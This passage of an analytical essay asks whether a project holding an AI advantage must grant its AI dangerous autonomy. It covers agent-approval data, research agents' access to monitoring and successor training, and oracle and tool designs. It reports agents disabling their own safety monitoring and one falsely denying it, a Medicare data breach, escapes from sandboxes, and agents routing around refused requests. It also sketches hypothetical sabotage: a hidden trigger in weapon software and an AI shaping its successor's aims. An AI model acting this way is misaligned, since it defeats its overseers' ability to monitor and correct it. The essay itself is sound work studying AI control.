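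Desperation can have the same effect without any commercial motive. Someone who is dying, or a government that is losing a war, might release a dangerous AI because a small chance of rescue is better than none. Other people might release one because they think confinement is wrong, perhaps because they see the AI as something like their child. Others might believe it is safe, either because it is too weak to do harm or because it has good values, which the 2018 list treats as separate reasons. The list also includes criminals and terrorists, who might want the harm.

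A long lead would remove some of these motives, since a project two years ahead has less to fear from competitors and is unlikely to be desperate. But it would probably become more confident. After a year in which reviewers had approved 50,000 actions and found nothing wrong, further review would seem pointless, and the evidence would support the people who proposed dropping it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) predicts that a superintelligent authority would gradually displace the less capable people who were supposed to govern it, because it would perform better. So a lead gives a project time for approvals but doesn't ensure that it will keep requiring them.

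People can also end up obeying an AI that nobody has released, like the corporate adviser whose advice no employee would risk rejecting. Sotala also describes officials who follow an AI's recommendations to avoid blame, and soldiers who use robots to locate snipers. Once the soldiers trust such a robot enough to fire wherever it points, their approval is only a formality, and letting the robot fire its own gun would change little else.

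Sotala's philosophical motive has become more prominent since he wrote. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by AI once superintelligence exists, though he would have preferred one. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control. The estimate is one writer's impression of a loosely defined group, and Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) opposes the idea but knows of no better plan that would be stable, except not building superintelligent AI. If some people inside a project want the AI to take charge eventually, its leaders can't assume that all staff will defend the approval process when it becomes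 inconvenient.

### How much independence users already grant

Claude Code, an AI agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic infers that these users had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. It therefore argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

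That conclusion is reasonable for programming, where people can test code before they release it, though Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers use it freely. Stepping in works less well when an agent does something harmful in one second, and it can also be physically difficult. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that users who regained control of an agent generally had to do so from outside the conversation, for example through a second device or an administrator.

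Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks. These figures are a poor guide to how long agents run now, because they are nearly a year old and the longest turns had become somewhat shorter by mid-February.

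Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the records sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. A project trying to keep close control would want the most supervision on the hardest work. But complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, as the formula implies.

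It is hard to tell from such records whether people stop checking because they trust the agent or because they are tired of being asked. Fatigue is clearly part of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking, when the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Even when a user refuses a request, the agent sometimes looks for another way to do the same thing.

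*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked changes in how often people approved code written by AI agents. Among reviewers who had dealt with several agents, the approval rate rose by roughly nine percentage points each for Codex, Copilot and Devin. The similar increases suggest that these reviewers had become more lenient in general, though all three agents may have improved over the same period. The rate for a fourth agent, Cursor, fell by about ten points, but the sample was very small.

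*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found no sign that people are more careful when they know the dangers. Those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents had nearly three times the odds of approving actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Developers in safety-critical work reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

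These are people's own accounts of everyday programming, and an officer asked to approve an attack would presumably take longer. But a project that wanted its AI to outpace every rival would first have to approve many smaller steps, most of them more like programming than like an attack. At Anthropic, which builds Claude, staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

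## Autonomy granted while the advantage is being built

A project must build its lead before using it, and AI now does much of that work. Suppose a project plans to have people approve every attack and every contract in any contest with a rival. If its AI has already spent two years writing the project's software and helping to train its own successors, the project may have granted the dangerous autonomy before the contest begins.

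Katzke and Futerman expected a sudden leap through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. Requiring people to approve every experiment would slow this down, because the AI can work faster than they can. So the pressure to loosen control may be greatest while the project is still doing research.

Stix and colleagues say this could lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause a loss of control, or could get them without help, and only a trigger is missing, which might come much later. They think society will probably reach this state unless it handles the economic and strategic pressures well. They also class AI research as a high-stakes setting, along with the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Research belongs on that list because a research agent needs access to some of the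 things that keep a project in control of its AI.

### What a research agent can use

To do research, an agent needs to read and change code. Some of a developer's code runs experiments, but some of it records what agents do, limits what they can reach and shuts them down. A misaligned agent that could edit these controls could free itself from supervision. The developer can put them off limits, but that restriction gets harder to maintain if people want the agent to fix whatever is broken.

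An agent also needs computing power, which can run extra copies of the agent as easily as it can run experiments. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models. An AI trying to seize power would want chips more than almost anything else. But these chips stay in the developer's buildings, where engineers can switch them off, so they are of limited use to such an AI unless it can hide what it is running.

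An agent that runs experiments on the developer's AI learns what the developer learns, including which kinds of misbehaviour the tests miss. The developer can delete the agent, but can't easily keep it ignorant of the safeguards while it does safety research.

The last form of autonomy is a role in training the next model. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI systems at Google DeepMind help researchers design, tune and debug their successors and generate training data for them. This work can affect a model's aims as well as its abilities. A misaligned AI might therefore try to give its successor aims like its own, then rely on people to give that successor control of money, accounts or weapons that they would never have given the first AI.

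It is unclear how well a misaligned agent could give a successor the aims it wants. Developers can't reliably do this, and the agent might find it just as difficult. It might find it easier to undermine the developers' attempts, for example by weakening the tests that the successor has to pass. People can still check the successor separately, but they may rely on tools that the agent helped to write.

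Even with all of these grants, an agent could not rule a country. It would have no army and no income, and it would stop working if engineers cut the electricity. The claim that a project gives away the decisive autonomy during research is therefore too strong if it means that the agent could take over at that point. A more convincing claim is that research access can weaken the monitoring, testing and knowledge that make it easier for the developer than for a rival to stop the AI. The project could then lose control later, after granting an amount of autonomy that would otherwise have been safe.

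### How much of the research AI does

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

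The remaining 12% or so is a substantial amount of work for AI to do without that help. The 88% is also hard to interpret, because someone who steers with one sentence counts the same as someone who writes half the code. It also doesn't measure how much of the work has to wait for people, which the speed of the research depends on.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. Kavukcuoglu didn't say that the process runs by itself, and Faisal reports that Google intends always to keep some human oversight.

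The October and November statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could be a major source of progress without raising the overall pace if progress from other sources was slowing. The October findings also came before the last of the four releases. Still, a company would like to find little acceleration when assessing its own safety and a lot when promoting its products.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR, a non-profit that assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, found in November 2026 that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

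OpenAI's global affairs chief made a comparable statement in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it can do so safely. But OpenAI's agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and the company wants to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision.

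Amodei's November essay also treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, companies have used AI for years to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt it, though AI may be capable of it soon.

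A laboratory could hand AI development over to AI gradually, with no obvious place to stop. It might let agents tune settings in March, choose experiments in June and allocate computing power in September. Each change could be reasonable, and no one would ever have to decide whether AI should be in charge of building AI.

METR's finding suggests that a project that refused all help from AI would advance roughly half as fast as a similar rival that accepted it. If the project began six months ahead, the rival would catch up in about a year. The competitive reading of "requires" is therefore more persuasive for research than for conversion, because a project with a decisive lead may have time for delays that a project still building its lead can't count on.

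The strict reading has less support. A project could get ahead in other ways, such as by buying far more chips. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Most research takes place on computers the developer can seal off, so it should be easier to confine an AI there than in a war. OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a test of how well such confinement works in practice.

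### How the limits held at OpenAI

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government only learned of this in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

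OpenAI announced its first large set of changes on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. It also tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

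By 9 September, OpenAI was monitoring everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test before wider use inside the company. Yet it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

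On 20 October, OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Three days later, OpenAI went further and announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, set out safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company's strongest models now continually test its containment. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects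 that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*).

OpenAI can also stop any research job from one place. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output stops too, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

These events are worrying because the agents overstepped their limits despite being much weaker than a superintelligence, and OpenAI has not suggested that they were trying to seize power. The September pause came about a month after the company announced tighter control of network access. If a developer can't reliably confine agents that are merely too persistent, it will probably have more trouble confining one that is more capable and deliberately trying to escape.

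On the other hand, OpenAI noticed these problems, stopped valuable work for 11 days and made changes that go beyond asking staff to be more careful. Cutting off the internet during training is a particularly good sign, because it took away access that the company's agents had been using. Most of the published cases date from before the August changes, so the total of 19 doesn't show that those changes failed. Aviation became much safer as investigators learned from accidents, and AI developers may be able to learn from theirs while the accidents remain small.

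*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to weigh these changes. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues argue that people can lose control by degrees, and to AI far below superintelligence.

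OpenAI has clearly improved its ability to intervene. An agent working 50 times faster than a person could still do about half an hour of human work in 35 seconds, but that gives it little time to copy itself elsewhere or do much damage. OpenAI's ability to detect when it should intervene is more doubtful. The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act, and an agent that weakens monitoring may prevent that decision. The automatic stop removes the delay in deciding, but it also depends on monitoring. The published cases are also necessarily ones that somebody eventually noticed.

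Halting an agent is also of little help if it has already influenced its successor. The developer would first have to suspect that something was wrong, then find the bad training data or go back to an earlier model. The Hugging Face agents' attempt on their grader was a long way from planting aims in a future model, but grades are part of how training shapes behaviour.

The record doesn't show that developers have already lost the ability to control their research agents, but it is a reason not to assume that research is safe simply because it happens in-house. Developers have stayed in charge so far because they could repair the limits they set on these agents, and doing so depends on having enough time between one generation of AI and the next.

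### Paying for control with a waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes a law to secure some of that time. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

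The proposal applies to the most troubling of the research grants, a part in building the next model. It wouldn't stop research in the meantime, because the company could keep using its previous model. The delay to each generation is therefore shorter than the wait itself. If the wait lasts *w* days and research goes *r* times faster with the new model than with the old one, then:

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

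If the wait ends before the next model is finished, a 60-day wait delays the company's research by about 5 days when the new model would make research 10% faster, 30 days when it would double the speed, and 54 days when it would raise it tenfold. The rule therefore causes the longest delays after a large jump in ability, when people also have the most to learn about the new model.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that a 60 to 90 day wait would, in total, postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the projection rests on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

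Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They explain that the best AI model already in use would be only slightly behind the new one. The two estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Gould and Bostock note that four months is much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

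A project with a six-month lead could accept this delay and stay ahead, though a five-month delay would leave it only one month ahead. If the rule were an American law, it wouldn't put any company in the United States behind another, but a project in China could gain on all of them. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Amodei's argument depends on shorter delays being enough.

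Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of how hard AI companies find it to balance safety with investor pressure. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay the two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the policy lasted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that once AI is improving itself, it may need only six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days, even if no research took place during them.

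Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Because other research continues, Lifland's model estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

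Even a few weeks' delay can be very useful if people already know what work needs doing. The postponement let the company move more than 100 staff to safety work and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many may have been trivial, but a research agent works inside those systems and could have come across the serious ones first.

Extra time helps less if people don't know how to recognise a misaligned model. A model that behaves well whenever it detects signs that people are watching could look as trustworthy on day 60 as on day 1. Throughout the wait, the previous model would keep its access to code, computing power and the training of its successor. The waiting period therefore leaves research agents' autonomy largely unchanged, but gives people longer to study each model before granting it that autonomy.

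## Using the AI only for answers and designs

A project could use its finished AI only as a consultant, with far less access than its research agents have. The AI would answer questions and produce designs on sealed computers, and people would decide what to build and then build it. Of all the routes from an AI lead to power over rivals, this one needs the least autonomy. If it works, the strict claim is false, because the project would have used a decisive advantage without giving the AI the means to seize it.

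### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares four kinds of AI system. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command at a time, and a sovereign acts on its own. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals, such as a program that plans driving routes.

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, records his view that oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less imitate the others. For example, a project that kept asking an oracle what a sovereign would do next, and then did it, would in effect have a slow sovereign. The three kinds therefore differ mainly in how people would control them. Bostrom also thought a project willing to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask for blueprints instead of actions.

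Bostrom thought that an oracle, an AI confined to answering questions, could still give its operator a decisive strategic advantage if it worked exactly as intended. He meant this as a warning, since the operator might use the power illegitimately, but it also supports the hope that a project could dominate its rivals while keeping its AI under close control. He added that using an oracle could be extremely dangerous for the operator, and that a lot could depend on which questions people asked, in what order, and who heard the answers.

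Holden Karnofsky made the case for tool AIs, and Gwern Branwen quotes him at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky observed that most software first calculates which action would best serve some purpose, then carries it out. Programmers can keep the first step and have the software display the result instead of acting on it. Google Maps, for example, finds a route and shows it to the driver, and deceiving people would not help it do so.

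Bostrom doubted that very capable tools would stay limited to answers and designs. Programmers might give a powerful tool only a test for success and let it search for anything that passes. To search well, the tool might have to plan the search, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Such a plan could begin with getting more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. If tools need searches this powerful, he thought, programmers would do better to build an agent on purpose, because they could see more easily what determines its behaviour.

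If an AI's only output is a document for engineers to read, it needs their help to carry out a plan, unless it can break out of its computers. So the main danger in this arrangement is that people will build or do something harmful because the AI recommended it.

### From a question to a fielded weapon

Israel selected Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, in 2007 and fielded the first battery in March 2011. Suppose a project with a superintelligent oracle wants interceptors that can stop long-range missiles, and gets them somewhat faster than Israel got Iron Dome. The times in this table are illustrative.

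| Step | Who acts | What people must check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the question | The project's leaders | Whether the question describes what they want | 1 week |
| Designing the interceptor | The AI, on sealed computers | Whether the AI has stayed inside them | 2 weeks |
| Reviewing the design | Engineers | Whether it should work, and whether it contains anything unexplained | 3 months |
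| Building and testing prototypes | Workshops and test crews | Whether the tests resemble a real attack | 10 months |
| Equipping factories and producing interceptors | Managers, suppliers and workers | Whether the products match the design | 14 months |
| Fielding them | The armed forces | Whether crews can operate and override them | 3 months |

The job takes about two and a half years, and the AI works for two weeks of it. An AI a thousand times faster would deliver the weapon only two weeks sooner. A better AI could shorten the later steps by designing something that existing factories can make, or that needs fewer test flights, but people would still have to install machines and fire rockets.

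A rival is unlikely to do nothing for thirty months. It could spot the test sites and factories in satellite photographs, then attack or ask its own AI to design decoys that fool the interceptors. This route therefore suits a project that is years ahead.

The last step raises a different problem, because software has to steer the interceptors. A long-range missile reaches its target about half an hour after launch, so crews have time to decide whether to fire but not to approve each course correction. The steering software can be quite simple and separate from the superintelligence that wrote it. But even if the project switched off the superintelligence the day the design was finished, it could still be relying on that AI's honesty two years later.

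### Answers that people can check

How risky this is depends on the *verification gap*, the difference between what people rely on in an answer and what they can confirm. The gap is smallest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, ordinary computers can't find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number in any reasonable time, but they can check a suggested pair by multiplying them in well under a second. A misaligned AI could refuse to answer such a question, but it couldn't pass off a wrong answer as right. This is one reason Bostrom could suggest that an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from its operator's.

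Machines are harder to check. Test crews can fire the interceptor at dummy warheads and count the hits, which works well for finding honest mistakes but poorly for finding sabotage. If the guidance software contained an instruction to miss whenever it received one particular 64-bit signal, testers trying a billion signals a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

Engineers would have a better chance of finding the instruction by reading the software. They could also ask the AI to explain its method and then write the software themselves. This would take longer and might produce a worse interceptor, because they may not be able to follow the AI's best design. The project would have to decide how much performance to give up for a weapon it understood.

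Strategic advice is harder to check than a design because a plan for a war or a negotiation usually gets one trial. The rival reacts to it, and nobody learns what would have happened under a different plan. If the plan fails, the leaders can't easily tell bad advice from bad luck. Even a plan that succeeds may have given the AI something the leaders didn't notice.

Persuasive material can influence the people who check it. A reviewer who finds a speech convincing knows that it works but not whether it is safe to use. Branwen notes that the people who rate AI answers for training are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong, or that is beyond their knowledge. An AI that wrote well enough to turn a rival's generals against their government could presumably also write a memo reassuring reviewers that the speech was safe.

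A project that wants to dominate its rivals faces a tradeoff between acting quickly and checking the AI's work. A plan of attack or a campaign of persuasion might bring power within weeks, but people can check very little of it in advance. They can check a machine's design much more thoroughly, but building the machine takes years.

### Evidence from mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, an AI that only supplied answers has already produced a great deal. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon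 a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The model could pursue an approach for hours without asking anyone, but people chose the problems and decided what to publish. Proving theorems also doesn't require money, customers or factories. This arrangement is close to Bostrom's oracle, and it produced results that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

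Failed attempts were also cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. It estimates the cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. A company can afford thousands of failures at that price if it can quickly pick out the good results, but a weapons project can't build 4,000 prototypes to find 240 that work.

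The quick way to check a proof was to use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. In one, the model gave a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region nobody had been able to exclude before. (The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced.) Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement of the theorem is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library. A mathematician can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

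Somebody does have to read them, as the mathematics blog Xena explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Its example is two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. But a similar mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

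About 290 of OpenAI's theorems had Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. In other work, the statement is too long to read quickly. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

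The papers without Lean code lacked this protection. OpenAI withdrew three of them for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

An earlier set of results shows how much of the checking an AI can safely do itself. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The AI could safely write the evidence for its own answers because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, although the part of Lean that enforces those rules has had at least one bug. A weapons project that let its AI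 write the test reports would have no comparable check.

An AI confined to giving answers can still act if an answer is a program and people run it. Even checking a proof can involve running code the AI wrote. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the author first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

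Most science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. No program can confirm from a design alone that an interceptor will hit its target, so crews have to build it and fire it. If AI makes designs easy to produce, untested ones will probably pile up, and testing will limit how fast development goes. Work after the design already takes up nearly all of the interceptor's timetable. If an AI produced a hundred promising weapon designs a week, the people running the project would be strongly tempted to let it run the tests too.

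The mathematical results are good evidence that people can get excellent answers from a tightly controlled AI. They are weaker evidence that such answers would give people power over their rivals, because a proof rarely helps anyone disarm an opponent. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the zeta function result as "none".

### Why tools might become agents

Branwen's essay is the main case against relying on tools. Its first, economic argument is that people want things done, so they will prefer a system that does them to one that gives advice. Anyone who keeps a person in the loop will also be slower, as Amdahl's law implies.

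Human involvement may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people team up with chess programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess players don't have to guard against betrayal by the program. People in a weapons project review the AI's designs partly to catch betrayal, so the review could be worth keeping even if it made the typical design slightly worse.

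Branwen's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as more useful. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen also argues that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions, and that it will do better wherever other actions help.

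This is persuasive about how to build a clever AI, but most of the actions that Branwen lists take place inside a computer. AlphaGo, for example, could play against itself without controlling any money. A project could give its AI complete freedom to choose data and plan its thinking on sealed machines, while people still decide what happens outside them. Of the three parts of autonomy, the AI would have independence but not breadth or resources.

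Physical experiments are an exception. An AI that could run a materials laboratory would learn faster than one that waited for technicians to run each test. That supports the competitive reading, because a rival might connect its AI to a laboratory. Branwen's argument also makes it less likely that a project's best oracle would be free of goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

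An honest tool might recommend that its owners stop using it as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the job than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the job itself. The AI could give this advice without any bad intentions, and a project that had asked how to beat its rivals quickly would find it hard to dismiss.

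### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a very capable system, called Scientist AI, that has no goals and can act only by answering. The paper argues that people are likely to lose control of an AI only if it has all three of intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own.

The system would have two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data *D* and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and estimates how probable the answer is across all the theories *T*:

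P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Suppose a project asks whether its interceptor will hit a target. If one theory has a weight of 0.8 and implies a 90% chance of a hit, and another has a weight of 0.2 and implies 40%, the answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%. Every question has one correct probability according to the world model, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system would only approximate this. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, whereas they think the risks from agents grow.

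The proposal responds to an old objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Grace, that even answering questions takes goals, because an AI has to decide what to learn and how to look for an answer. Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that these decisions need not involve preferences about the world. Their system would train on fixed data and change only its own internal settings, so it would gain nothing from influencing people. They also suggest asking it about imaginary situations in which it doesn't exist, so that it can't choose self-fulfilling predictions.

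Their paper is a research plan that also describes what could go wrong. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and feeding the answers to software that acts on them. A user could also ask it to help design a biological weapon. And if people ask for plans of action, some of the danger returns even without rewards, because a plan likely to reach its goal may include gaining power or getting around a safety rule. A project trying to dominate its rivals would want such plans.

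Scientist AI may be more useful to such a project as an inspector. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's answer is to cause harm, and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. An ordinary agent could design the interceptor, and Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the guidance software contains a hidden instruction. If this worked, it would narrow the verification gap considerably. But the inspector would have to be at least as capable as the designer, and people would need good reasons, independent of the inspector, to trust it.

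### Carrying out plans that nobody can assess

Suppose an oracle AI gives a project's leaders a 400-page plan for making a rival give up its weapons. Each step looks ordinary, such as buying a port, moving a fleet or offering a loan, and nobody can explain why the steps together should make the rival disarm. The leaders approve each one. They formally have close control, because the AI holds no resources and they can switch it off at any time.

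People often follow plans they can't assess and still keep control of their lives. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, but can look at the results of earlier operations and ask another surgeon. The surgeon also has little to gain by harming the patient. A project that follows an AI's plans has weaker versions of these protections. The AI's record on small plans may not predict how it will behave when a plan could give it power, and a second copy of the same AI doesn't provide an independent opinion. A misaligned AI may also have a great deal to gain by harming the project.

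Asking the AI to describe the outcome in advance is of limited help because, as Grace points out, any description of a large and complicated future has to leave out most of it. People will notice a subtle flaw only if the AI draws attention to it, and the AI can do that only if it realises that they might object. A description is therefore useful when the AI is unsure what people want, but it does little good when the AI is confidently wrong and even less when the AI is hiding something.

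The leaders could regain some control by limiting the form of the answers. If they write eight plans themselves and ask the AI to pick one, the worst it can do is pick the worst of eight plans that they already understand. But it can never suggest a ninth, and much of the reason for building a superintelligence is to get ideas that people wouldn't have had. A less restrictive option is to let the AI propose anything but adopt only the parts that people can explain in their own words. That would probably work well for an interceptor, which engineers can take apart, and badly for a strategy whose parts make sense only together.

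Leaders who follow a plan they don't understand can still veto it, which they couldn't do if the AI commanded the fleet itself. But using the veto becomes riskier as the plan goes on. In the first month they can cancel the loan and keep the fleet in port. Two years later, with the fleet abroad and the old defences scrapped on the AI's advice, they may be safer finishing the plan than abandoning it, even if they have begun to suspect what it is for.

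## Using the AI for one limited action

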